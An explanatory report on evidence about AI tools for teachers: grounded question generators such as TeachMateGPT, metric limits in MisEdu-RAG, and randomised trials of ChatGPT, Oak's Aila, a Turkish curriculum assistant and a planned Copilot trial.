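The students did not notice any signs of AI writing. Of the 22 whose interviews the researchers analysed, 12 considered AI-written information as useful for making decisions as human-written information. Three said they disliked AI information but admitted that it had helped them. The effect of swapping the sources is unclear because the paper's table of results shows that students were more likely to change their opinions when the sources were wrong, but its text says they were less likely to.

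The paper also reports that students changed their minds less often about the chemistry issues. Those without a chemistry background struggled to follow the evidence, so they relied on the conclusions in the passages and tended to keep their first opinion. Chemistry students said they could check claims quickly. However, the type of issue is not among the significant predictors in the paper's table, although familiarity is. Students were less likely to change their minds about issues they already knew.

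These results don't show whether students decided correctly, and some questions, such as whether to ban TikTok, have no agreed right answer. The researchers also fact-checked every passage before the experiment. Five reviewers, several with relevant scientific training, rated the passages for accuracy and usefulness, and the study included only passages that averaged more than 4 out of 5. So the study shows that readers can find AI text about as useful as human text after someone has removed the errors.

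### TeachMateGPT

*TeachMateGPT* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) describes a grounded tool that writes science questions in Bangla from Bangladesh's official Class 8 textbook, which has 14 chapters and 156 pages. The tool stores the book's text in passages of three sizes, so it can retrieve either a single definition or most of a lesson.

A teacher asks the tool for questions on a topic at a chosen level of difficulty. If the request is too vague, the tool prompts the teacher for more detail. It then searches the textbook both by meaning and by exact wording, because a search by meaning alone can easily miss scientific terms. Before writing any questions, it counts how many of the concepts in the request appear in the passages it found. If too few appear, it declines the request and prompts the teacher for a more specific one.

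When there is enough material, GPT-4o mini writes either multiple-choice questions or "creative questions", a Bangladeshi exam format with a short scenario followed by four increasingly demanding parts. The tool then compares each question with the passages and flags weakly supported questions. The teacher sees each question with its evidence and the result of the check, and decides whether to use it.

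The researchers compared the tool with ten others, including simpler versions of it and other published kinds of RAG. The table shows four of these 11 tools.

| Version | Faithfulness (0–1) | Needed information retrieved (0–1) | Usefulness to teachers (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RAG | 0.68 | 0.58 | 2.00 |
| CRAG, which evaluates and repairs its searches | 0.86 | 0.85 | 3.95 |
| TeachMateGPT without the final check | 0.79 | 0.89 | 3.55 |
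| TeachMateGPT | 0.96 | 0.91 | 4.80 |

Faithfulness, scored by another model, GPT-4.1, measures how fully the retrieved passages support what the tool wrote. It doesn't measure accuracy, so a question that repeats a textbook mistake can get full marks, and a true fact from the model's training lowers the score if the passages don't contain it. The simple version's score of 0.68 therefore doesn't mean that a third of its content was false.

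Three practising science teachers rated usefulness without knowing which version had written each question. A score of 2 meant a question needed major revisions, and 5 meant it was ready for class. An increase from 2.00 to 4.80 would save a teacher a lot of editing. But three teachers are too few to represent the profession, and Faria and colleagues say the ratings are only indicative.

The comparison also leaves out open chatbots, which most teachers already have, so it doesn't show how much adding a textbook improves the answers. Simple RAG used a textbook too, so the increase from 0.68 to 0.96 shows the benefit of better searching and checking. Simple RAG was also a weak baseline, since it found only a little over half of the information it needed. The improvement over CRAG was smaller, from 0.86 to 0.96.

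Removing the final check reduced faithfulness to 0.79, the largest drop from removing any one component. This is puzzling because the check only flags weak questions and doesn't reword them. The researchers may have scored a selection of questions that had done well in the check. If so, part of the improvement came from choosing better questions rather than writing better ones.

An audit checked the scenarios in all 55 creative questions and 15 of the 143 multiple-choice questions, and found no invented facts. This is encouraging for the scenarios, but the multiple-choice sample was too small to be reassuring. Even if 18% of the multiple-choice questions had an invented fact, a random sample of 15 would have about a 5% chance of containing none of those questions.

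### A comparison with no retrieval

*MisEdu-RAG* (Guo, Lu and Lin, 2026) tests a tool that advises new maths teachers on how to respond to pupils' mistakes, and includes a model with no documents for comparison. The tool retrieves material from educational reports, curriculum standards and a partly synthetic collection of 12,000 mistakes, each with a teacher's solution. The researchers scored each system's answers by how close they were in meaning to the reference solutions, with 1 as the closest match.

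With GPT-4o mini, the model alone scored 0.577, simple RAG 0.614, and the full tool 0.648. The order was the same for the three other models tested. Retrieval therefore moved the answers closer to the experts' solutions, but simple RAG did so only slightly. Even these gains may be overstated, because the test questions and some of the tool's source material came from the same collection, so the tool could have retrieved cases that closely resembled the answer key.

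One of the paper's examples shows the weakness of this measure. The question is how to help pupils who make mistakes when adding 1⅖ and 2⅗. The reference solution is to add the whole numbers and the fractions separately, then combine them. One of the RAG systems gave the opposite advice, to add them "at the same time, not separately", but still scored 0.73 for similarity. The model alone scored 0.64 for vague but harmless advice about drawing a number line. The full tool scored highest, at 0.78, for advice to convert both numbers to improper fractions, which is correct (7/5 + 13/5 = 4) but isn't the method in the reference.

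Similarity scores compare an answer's wording with a reference text, so wrong advice can score well and good advice can score badly. A maths teacher reading the answers would see this immediately. The scores help developers compare versions of a tool, but they are a poor guide for teachers to how often its answers are right.

### England's 67% and 92%

In August 2024, England's Department for Education said that giving AI models education data had increased their accuracy from 67% to 92%, according to Schools Week's *3m government AI content store to help teachers plan lessons*. If both figures come from the same test, errors fell by about three quarters, from 33 in 100 to 8.

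The department's technical report *Use Cases for Generative AI in Education* (2024) describes a tool with a much narrower purpose than answering teachers' questions. Faculty, a British AI company, built it over about 12 weeks with advice from a small group of educators. A teacher pastes in writing by a Year 4 pupil, aged 8 or 9. The tool marks mistakes in spelling, punctuation and grammar, using the National Curriculum to match each mistake to a year group. It then writes feedback for the teacher and the pupil, and makes practice worksheets.

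Faculty measured the tool's accuracy at detecting mistakes as the percentage it found in a set of test sentences. The 67% and 92% probably come from this kind of test. If so, the improved tool missed 8% of children's writing mistakes instead of 33%. That would be useful for marking, but it would be very little evidence about whether a chatbot with a curriculum answers history or science questions more accurately. This measure also doesn't count the times a tool marks correct writing as wrong.

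The developers changed their methods as well as the data. They tried a rule-based language checker on its own, then a method using GPT, and then improved versions of both. They also had to turn the National Curriculum into a structured list of errors that software could use. The report recommends combining fixed rules with AI, and says that models are more accurate when requirements are highly structured. A school that only uploads its curriculum documents to a chatbot shouldn't expect the same improvement.

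The government announced the figures alongside plans for a "content store", a collection of education data that companies could use to build AI tools. Computing's *Faculty AI wins £3m education contract for ‘content store’* reports that the store would hold curriculum material and anonymised pupil assessments, for tasks such as marking and lesson planning. Faculty, which had also built the test tool, won the £3 million contract to build the store.

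Faculty said that it would work with three education organisations and consult schools and colleges, and that the store would build confidence in AI by making materials safe and evidence-based. Schools Week reports that developers who won funding in a related competition had until March 2025 to build tools for feedback and marking. These accounts describe what the store was meant to do and include no results from tools that use it. The figures from the Year 4 tool can't substitute for such results, because a lesson planner that uses the store would do a different task.

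### Closely grounded answers and useful ones

Even when the source material is good, people may not want the answer that follows it most closely. In *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering* (2023), Levonian and colleagues found that people did not always prefer the most closely grounded answers to maths questions, and described this as a trade-off between groundedness and human preference.

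Suppose a pupil asks why dividing by a half makes a number bigger, and the textbook gives only the rule of turning the second fraction upside down and multiplying. An answer that sticks to the textbook will repeat the rule, but the pupil would probably rather hear that six pizzas cut into halves make 12 pieces. A strict measure of faithfulness would give the pizza answer a lower score because the pizzas are not in the textbook.

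The newer results for TeachMateGPT show no such conflict. Across all 11 versions, faithfulness and the teachers' ratings of usefulness correlate at about 0.96, or 0.85 without the best and worst versions. The tool's purpose probably explains much of the difference. A teacher preparing pupils for an exam on a set textbook wants questions that match the book, so even a correct question about something outside it is a nuisance.

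But even exam questions need some invention, because a creative question has to begin with a scenario. Only 7% of TeachMateGPT's first attempts at creative questions passed its format checks, mainly because the narrative style was wrong. After the researchers adjusted the style, all of them passed.

Shapiro and Lindemann, who built the tutor for business students in Canada, found a similar problem when they tried to detect unsupported statements automatically. Their checker labelled each statement as supported by the source, contradicted by it, or neither. It labelled an invented but legitimate teaching example "neither", so a tutor that removed every unsupported statement would have removed that example. The checker also missed two errors that contradicted the source.

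Teachers can avoid some of this conflict by requiring facts, such as dates and definitions, to match the source, while allowing illustrations, such as analogies, that aren't in the source as long as they don't imply anything false. A tool could help by marking which parts of an answer come from the documents and which the model made up as examples.

### Missing passages and misread conditions

A grounded tool can't retrieve what its collection doesn't contain. TeachMateGPT works only with text, so it discards the textbook's circuit diagrams, ray diagrams and labelled drawings or turns them into words. It can't write questions that require pupils to read a diagram, although these are common in Bangladeshi exams. It also uses AI to read scanned pages, and the AI can garble mathematical notation or miss text, so the collection may be less accurate than the experts' book.

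More often, a passage exists but the tool fails to find it. In Shapiro and Lindemann's test of 400 conversation turns across five courses, the tutor found no suitable passage for 93. Some were requests it was right to refuse. Of the others, 66 covered 24 topics, and when the researchers searched for these topics in clearer words, they found material on 19. The other five needed further investigation of the course material or its index. If a teacher gets no answer, it is therefore worth naming the concept directly before concluding that the documents don't cover it.

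Finding material to answer a follow-up question is particularly hard because the question may not name its topic. For example, after an explanation of an investment's value, a student might ask "Can you show me that with numbers?" In one course, the tutor identified the topic of 31 of 60 follow-ups. After the researchers improved how it used the earlier conversation, it identified all 60 without switching to a more powerful language model.

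A model can find the right passage and still give a wrong answer if it misreads the passage's conditions. Shapiro and Lindemann tested a larger model that had to quote its evidence exactly. In one answer, the model presented a qualified benefit of holding cash as guaranteed. The answer passed the automatic checks, which confirmed that the quotation was in the source but not that the explanation preserved its meaning.

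The same could easily happen with education research. A chatbot might cite the right page about a reading programme but leave out that the programme had helped only struggling readers taught in small groups by trained staff.

Whether grounding makes answers more accurate overall depends on how often the tool finds the right passage and what it does when it doesn't. If r is the share of questions for which it finds the right passage, a is its accuracy on those questions, and b is its accuracy on the rest, then:

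overall accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose, with invented figures, that an open chatbot gets 90 of 100 questions right from memory. A tool that answers from expert material finds the right passage for 80 of the 100 and answers 95% of those correctly, which gives 76 right answers. Its result on the other 20 depends on its design, so its total could be anywhere from 76 to 96.

| Tool | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
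|---|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Grounded, uses its memory for the other 20 (90% right) | 94 | 6 | 0 |
| Grounded, misled by poor passages for the other 20 (60% right) | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| Grounded, declines the other 20 | 76 | 4 | 20 |

If poor passages reduce the tool's accuracy this much, it has to find the right passage for about 86% of questions to match the open chatbot. That threshold rises as open chatbots become more accurate without source passages. Expert material should therefore help most with questions that general models answer badly, such as what a particular exam board requires or what changed in this year's curriculum.

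The tool that declines some requests gives the fewest right answers and the fewest wrong ones. TeachMateGPT, which has this design, declined two of 16 clear science requests in one test. Its developers did not measure how often it declines requests it could have answered well. A teacher with the textbook on the desk can look up an unanswered question in a few minutes, while a wrong answer may reach the class. A teacher without the textbook might reasonably prefer the tool that answers from its training data, provided it makes clear when it is doing so.

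## What school trials of AI planning tools found

A tool built on expert material can answer accurately in a laboratory but make little difference in a school if teachers don't use it or use it badly. Three randomised trials tested AI planning tools with working teachers for ten weeks of an ordinary term. One used ChatGPT, an open chatbot, and the other two used assistants tailored to a national curriculum.

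### ChatGPT in 68 schools

*ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 259 science teachers in 68 English secondary schools in the summer term of 2024. The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) ran the trial, and the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that pays for many school trials in England, helped fund it. The researchers assigned whole schools rather than individual teachers, because colleagues who plan together might have passed ChatGPT's material to the comparison group.

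The researchers asked teachers in 34 schools to use ChatGPT when preparing lessons for Years 7 and 8 (ages 11 to 13). These teachers had an online guide with example prompts and a warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Teachers in the other 34 schools were asked not to use generative AI, but they could still use textbooks, websites and their department's shared resources.

Everyone recorded their planning time in a weekly diary. The main comparison covered weeks six to ten, after the ChatGPT group had had time to learn the tool. In those weeks, the ChatGPT group spent an average of 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons, 31% less than the comparison group's 81.5 minutes.

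The diaries covered all lesson preparation, so the total should include any time teachers spent correcting ChatGPT's output. This saving is therefore more convincing than the one in Ipsos's survey, which may not have counted the time spent checking. But a teacher who skipped the checking would have recorded an even larger saving, which would look like a success.

Teachers used ChatGPT for only about a third of the lessons, usually for one or two activities, such as writing a quiz or finding ideas. They used it less as the trial went on. Poet and Aston, in *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time*, add that teachers rarely asked ChatGPT to revise its answers, although doing so made a big difference. Its default style was too dense for many pupils of this age, and teachers who got suitable text had typically specified a reading age.

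The researchers collected examples of the resources that teachers had made. A panel of science teachers ranked them without knowing the purpose of the project, and the researchers found no evidence that the two groups' resources differed in quality. Poet and Aston are cautious about this result because teachers sent in fewer resources than the researchers had hoped for and chose which ones to send. If most teachers sent the worksheet they were happiest with, the comparison could have missed a difference in what pupils usually got.

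The ranking also can't show how many errors the resources contained. According to Schools Week's *Using ChatGPT can cut lesson planning*, the teachers' opinions of their resources agreed with the panel's.

In a survey after the trial, 75% of the ChatGPT users who answered said the tool had a positive impact on their lesson planning, and 44% said it had helped them teach creatively. Only 68 of the 129 teachers in the ChatGPT group answered these questions, according to EEF's *Teachers using ChatGPT alongside a guide to support them to use it*. The results therefore leave out nearly half the group, perhaps including many who had given up on the tool.

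The trial did not test pupils, although EEF had originally wanted their attainment to be the main outcome. In the study plan, also called *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, Roy, Aston and colleagues explain why they decided against it. They would have needed 156 schools to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on a standardised science test. But only about a third of the test would have covered topics taught that term, which would have diluted an effect of 0.2 to about 0.07. The number of schools needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting 0.07 would have taken roughly eight times as many, or more than 1,200.

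The model is also very old. Teachers were meant to use the free ChatGPT 3.5, so that nobody had to pay and everyone had the same version. During the study, OpenAI added limited access to GPT-4o to the free service, so some teachers may have used a better model for some of their lessons.

### How Aila works

Oak National Academy, a government-backed provider of free lesson resources in England, launched its AI lesson assistant, Aila, in September 2024. A teacher chooses a year group, subject and topic, and Aila suggests a learning objective based on the National Curriculum, then activities. The teacher then changes the plan step by step, either in conversation with Aila or offline.

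Aila uses retrieval-augmented generation. It searches Oak's lessons, which teachers and subject experts wrote and checked, shows the teacher similar ones, and uses their content in the new plan. The government's public record of the tool, *Oak National Academy*, lists OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model behind the conversation. In *How can we drive up quality standards in AI-generated teaching resources?*, Oak's staff say they also put their curriculum design principles into the model's instructions, with examples of what to do and what to avoid. They built a separate AI tool to judge the output's quality, and describe using it to improve multiple-choice questions.

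Oak National Academy says on its blog that Aila draws on these resources "wherever possible", so the model may write from its training data when Oak has no suitable lesson.

### Aila in 108 schools

NFER also ran the trial of Aila, in the autumn term of 2025. EEF's *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter* reports that 464 teachers of Years 3 to 6 (ages 7 to 11) in 108 primary schools took part. The trial covered all the subjects they taught. One group was meant to plan with Aila and the other to avoid it, but both could use other AI tools, such as ChatGPT.

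Teachers in the Aila group spent about two and a half hours a week on preparation, and the comparison group spent three hours and 19 minutes. This is an average saving of about 49 minutes a week, or 24%. EEF gave this finding a "high" security rating, meaning that it is highly confident in the result. It gave the time saving in the ChatGPT trial the same rating.

The 24% saving in planning time is surprising because teachers used Aila so little. EEF's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports that teachers used it for around 7% of lessons in an average week. About a fifth of the group never used it, and use declined over the ten weeks. If every lesson took the same time to plan, those lessons would account for only 7% of planning time, so Aila could not save 24% even if it eliminated their planning entirely. To produce the whole saving, lessons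 planned with Aila would otherwise have had to take at least 3.4 times as long to plan as the average lesson.

That is possible, because Aila's main function is to plan lessons from scratch, which takes much longer than adapting last year's slides. In *Can AI give teachers their Sunday nights back?*, Hills and Henkel (2026) attribute the entire saving to these 7% of lessons. In their podcast, John Roberts, Oak's interim chief executive, emphasises how long new teachers spend planning from scratch.

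Other explanations are also possible. Teachers encouraged to use one AI tool may have started using others more often. The teachers knew which group they were in, so some in the Aila group may have tried to finish faster or underestimated their time in the diaries. Teachers who used Aila more saved more time, which supports Hills and Henkel's explanation. But teachers chose how much to use it, so the heavier users may have differed from the others in other ways.

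The time saving in the ChatGPT trial is also hard to explain, though less so. Teachers in the ChatGPT group taught about five hours of Year 7 and 8 science a week and used ChatGPT for about a third of those lessons. If all the saving came from the lessons where they used ChatGPT, they saved about 15 minutes per hour taught. The comparison group spent only about 16 minutes planning each hour, so ChatGPT would have had to replace nearly all the planning for an average lesson, yet teachers mostly used it for a quiz or a few ideas. They may have used it for lessons that needed more preparation than usual.

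According to NFER's *Frequently asked questions*, the trial included only teachers who expected to make at least some resources from scratch. So a school that buys ready-made lessons for every subject should expect to save less time.

### What the quality result covers

Independent teachers assessed the Aila group's lesson resources and found them no worse than the comparison group's. NFER had asked each participant for two lesson plans. EEF's *New trial will find out if Oak’s AI-powered lesson planning tool can* explained beforehand that the assessors were not meant to know whether a teacher had used Aila.

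This result covers all the plans the Aila group sent in, so its meaning depends on how many of them teachers had made with Aila. If the share was as low as in their ordinary teaching, about 7%, even a serious problem with Aila's plans would barely affect the result. For example, if assessors marked plans out of 10 and Aila's plans scored two marks lower than the others, the group's average would fall by only 0.14. If teachers made most of the plans with Aila, the result is much more reassuring.

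Many teachers adapted Aila's output before using it in class, as Oak intends, so the assessors probably saw many plans that a teacher had already improved. Edited plans are the right ones to assess for pupils, who receive that version, but their quality reflects the combined work of teachers and Aila and gives little indication of how much of Aila's first draft was usable. EEF's findings include almost no detail about the edits themselves. A teacher who shortened a task for a slower class and one who corrected a false statement about the Romans would both count as having adapted the plan.

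In the survey after the trial, fewer than one in five teachers felt that using Aila had meaningfully changed their teaching or planning. EEF suggests this could be partly because many were already confident planners. A simpler explanation is that teachers used Aila for only one lesson in fourteen.

This figure doesn't conflict with the 75% who were positive about ChatGPT, because a teacher who saves half an hour on a quiz could truthfully report both a positive impact on planning and no change in teaching. Low use of Aila isn't good evidence of distrust, because many teachers preferred other AI tools and they often had existing lessons to adapt. Some teachers found Aila accessible and liked its fit with the curriculum.

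### Why 69% and 76% can't be ranked

Both English trials measured time saved against a comparison group, but only the comparison group in the Aila trial could use other AI tools. The larger percentage saving for the open chatbot therefore may not mean that it saves more time than a curriculum-based assistant.

| | ChatGPT trial | Aila trial |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Summer 2024 | Autumn 2025 |
| Lessons | Science, ages 11–13 | All subjects, ages 7–11 |
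| Comparison group | No generative AI | Any AI tool except Aila |
| Share of lessons planned with the tool | About a third | About 7% |
| Weekly planning, comparison group | 81.5 minutes | 199 minutes |
| Weekly planning, tool group | 56.2 minutes | About 150 minutes |
| Time taken, relative to comparison group | 69% | 76% |

Let c be the time the Aila trial's comparison group spent planning, as a share of what they would have spent with no AI. Then:

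time with Aila, relative to no AI = 0.76 × c

If the comparison group saved no time by using other tools, planning with Aila took 76% of the time it would have taken without AI. If other tools saved the group 9%, the figure is 69%, the same as for ChatGPT. If they saved 20%, the figure is 61%, and Aila would look better than ChatGPT. Measuring the time other tools saved would have required another group of teachers who used no AI.

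In their 2024 ChatGPT trial, Roy, Aston and colleagues banned the comparison group from using AI because this was closest to how teachers worked before ChatGPT appeared. They knew the ban was no longer "business as usual", since a November 2023 poll had found that 42% of teachers already used AI. By the time of the Aila trial in autumn 2025, the comparison group had to be allowed other AI tools to reflect ordinary practice. Both choices make sense, but the ChatGPT trial estimates the time teachers save by starting to use AI, while the Aila trial estimates the time saved by adding one more tool.

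Even a known value of c would not settle which tool is faster, because a secondary science specialist who already has plenty of tested practicals has different work to save than a primary teacher planning history, maths and art in the same week. Comparing the minutes saved, 49 against 25, does not settle it either, because the ChatGPT trial counted only part of most teachers' timetables.

### The Turkish trial

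Neither English trial measured what happened to pupils, but a trial in a chain of private schools in Turkey did (Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, 2026, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*). It followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 middle and high school students for ten weeks in spring 2025, according to *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026). Some teachers got a ChatGPT-based assistant customised to Turkey's national curriculum, while the rest taught as usual and could use other AI tools. *Efficient ≠ Good*, Kirschner's critical commentary on AI in teaching, says that the assistant ran on GPT-4o and that some of the teachers who had it also got weekly reminders with statistics on their own use.

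Students' intrinsic motivation, or interest in a subject for its own sake, was 0.11 standard deviations lower when their teachers had the assistant. They rated those courses as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. The effect is small, equivalent to moving an average student from the middle of the comparison group to about the 46th percentile. The difference was larger for students whose teachers had used AI heavily before the trial.

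Average achievement did not change significantly. But among students of lower-performing teachers, achievement fell by 0.129 standard deviations and confidence by 0.183. Students of stronger teachers had no reliable loss and may have gained slightly. The achievement scores came from standardised exams set outside the schools, so strict or generous marking by a student's teacher can't explain these results.

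Barshay describes the lower-performing teachers as those whose students had lower marks before the trial. This is a reasonable but imperfect measure of teaching quality, since a good teacher may have a struggling class. Some of the harm may therefore have depended on the students rather than the teacher, because a class that already finds a subject hard could suffer more from an unclear handout.

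Kirschner notes that the exams had a ceiling effect: many students scored near the maximum. Such exams can show a fall in scores but not much of a rise. If the assistant helped students of strong teachers, the results may miss some of the benefit, and the true average effect could be slightly better than it appears. The ceiling effect is much less likely to explain the lower scores among students of weaker teachers.

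The comparison group was free to use AI, which could also have hidden some harm. If AI-written material in general bores students, and half of the comparison group used it too, the measured gap would be smaller than the gap between teaching with AI and teaching without it. But if the problem was specific to this assistant, the estimate describes the assistant's effect more directly and might not apply to other tools.

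Teachers could not easily see the effect for themselves. On average, their beliefs about whether AI helps or harms learning did not change during the trial, but those who had used AI more beforehand became more pessimistic and those who had used it less became more optimistic. Sungu and colleagues suggest that people are amazed by AI at first and notice its drawbacks later. That fits the heavier users, whose students' motivation fell more, but the lighter users may not have had enough time to become disappointed.

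### Why students may have done worse

The researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials that teachers made with the assistant, so the cause is unknown. Alp Sungu told Barshay that teachers who use AI material may lose their personal voice, and that very uniform lessons become boring. This would explain the fall in motivation. Sungu suspects that exam results were lower because weaker teachers use AI drafts unchanged, while stronger ones revise them.

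Kirschner's account of how teachers used the assistant offers some support for this. About two thirds of their conversations were requests for finished material, such as lecture notes, homework and exams. A much smaller share concerned students' misconceptions or adapting work for different students. The median conversation contained only two prompts, which the researchers interpret as a sign that teachers accepted the output with little revision.

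A conversation with only two prompts doesn't prove that a teacher did little editing, because a teacher can ask for a worksheet once, copy it into a word processor and spend half an hour rewriting it. Teachers in the ChatGPT trial also rarely refined their prompts, and many in the Aila trial edited their plans after getting them. Finding out whether weaker teachers edited less would require comparing what the assistant wrote with what the class received.

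Factual errors are another possible cause. Teachers who know less about a subject should miss more of them, which would explain why achievement fell only among students of weaker teachers. But errors don't explain the fall in motivation very well, because students who don't notice a false statement have no reason to find it dull. Average achievement also didn't change significantly, which makes widespread serious errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

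Kirschner offers a third explanation, that planning is how teachers come to understand the content and think about their students. Choosing an example makes a teacher consider why a student might misunderstand it, which a teacher who is given a good example may never do. If Kirschner is right, even accurate material could lead to worse teaching, and a better model would not solve the problem. Kirschner accepts that the same would apply to any ready-made lesson, including one written by a colleague.

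The students' beliefs may also have mattered. If they recognised the material as AI-written, they may have concluded that their teacher had put less work into it, like the US students who thought a human instructor had invested more in feedback. Nobody has reported whether students knew which teachers had the assistant. Asking them would have taken little effort, and would help show whether they disliked the text itself or the fact that AI wrote it.

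The best response depends on which explanation is right. A school worried about errors should give weaker teachers a collection of checked material and time to compare AI drafts with it. That would do little for bored students, who might benefit more if teachers wrote their own explanations and used AI for quizzes. If the problem is that teachers think less when AI plans for them, they should plan the lesson first and then ask AI for help.

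### What the trials show about curated tools

None of the trials compared a curated tool directly with an open chatbot. The Aila trial comes closest, because teachers in the comparison group could use ChatGPT, though nobody told them to. It shows that offering teachers Aila saved time on top of whatever else they were using. Oak's lessons may not have been the reason, since an assistant with the same step-by-step format but no expert lessons behind it might have saved as much time.

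It is similarly unclear what the AI contributed. NFER asked both groups not to look for new resources on Oak's website, so only the Aila group could get new Oak material, and only through Aila. This kept the groups distinct, but it meant the trial did not compare Aila with another free way to save time, which is to download an Oak lesson written entirely by experts and change a few slides. A trial with four groups, one each using Oak's website, ChatGPT, Aila and none of these, could show what Oak's material and the AI each add.

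The Turkish assistant shows that fitting a tool to a national curriculum does not guarantee that students will benefit. But the trial had no group using an uncustomised version, so we can't tell whether customisation helped, hurt or made no difference. Customisation may have made the materials more accurate while something else reduced motivation.

Curation can affect trust even where its effect on accuracy is unknown. Oak's blog quotes a secondary school teacher who has "faith" in Aila because it draws on Oak's existing materials. That is trust in the people who wrote those materials, and they did not write Aila's new text. The quotation comes from Oak's own early research, so it isn't evidence of how common this view is. In the trial, most teachers did not make Aila their usual tool, despite Oak's reputation.

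The published findings from these trials don't include a count of factual errors, either in what the tools wrote or in what reached pupils. Laboratory tests of grounded tools can't supply this count, because they leave out the teacher's editing. Such errors do reach pupils. A teacher who commented on Kirschner's article described AI-written material that cited an invented episode of a television series. A student who couldn't find the episode asked for help, and the teacher recognised which one the material should have named.

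Researchers could measure both how accurate AI drafts are and how well teachers check them by collecting each draft along with the version the teacher used. If subject experts found 40 errors in the drafts and 10 of them were still in the final versions, teachers would have removed 75%. Such a study would give the first good estimate of what share of errors working teachers catch during ordinary planning.

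The teachers who save the most time may also be the least able to check the output. In the ChatGPT trial, teachers who were less confident in their subject saved more time, and Poet and Aston point out that checking accuracy may be a bigger task for them. In the Aila trial, the benefits were greatest for new teachers and those with less confidence in their subject or teaching knowledge, and teachers found Aila particularly useful for unfamiliar topics. The Turkish results raise the possibility that these teachers' students do worse as a result, but they don't establish it, because teachers who lack confidence don't necessarily teach poorly, and many new teachers are good. A trial that measured planning time and students' results for the same teachers could test this.

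### The Copilot trial planned for 2027

The next EEF-funded trial will test a short guide to Microsoft Copilot with teachers of 16- to 19-year-olds. According to EEF's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*, each college will nominate at least five subject departments, and the researchers will randomly choose which departments get the guide in February 2027. The others will carry on as usual until the trial ends. Every participating teacher must have access to Copilot, and those without the guide can still use it or any other AI tool, so the trial will measure the effect of the guide rather than of Copilot itself.

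The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, wrote the guide and will also evaluate it. Departments in the same college may share the guide, which would make the groups more alike and make the guide look less useful than it is. To discourage this, each college site will receive £100 if its teachers do not share it.

Teachers will fill in weekly diaries from February to May, and the researchers will also use surveys and some lesson observations. A few colleges may host focus groups with learners, who could say whether lessons had become duller, as the Turkish students did. About half of the teachers will share lesson materials for a quality assessment. If the assessors also check the facts in them, they could find out how many errors the teachers missed.
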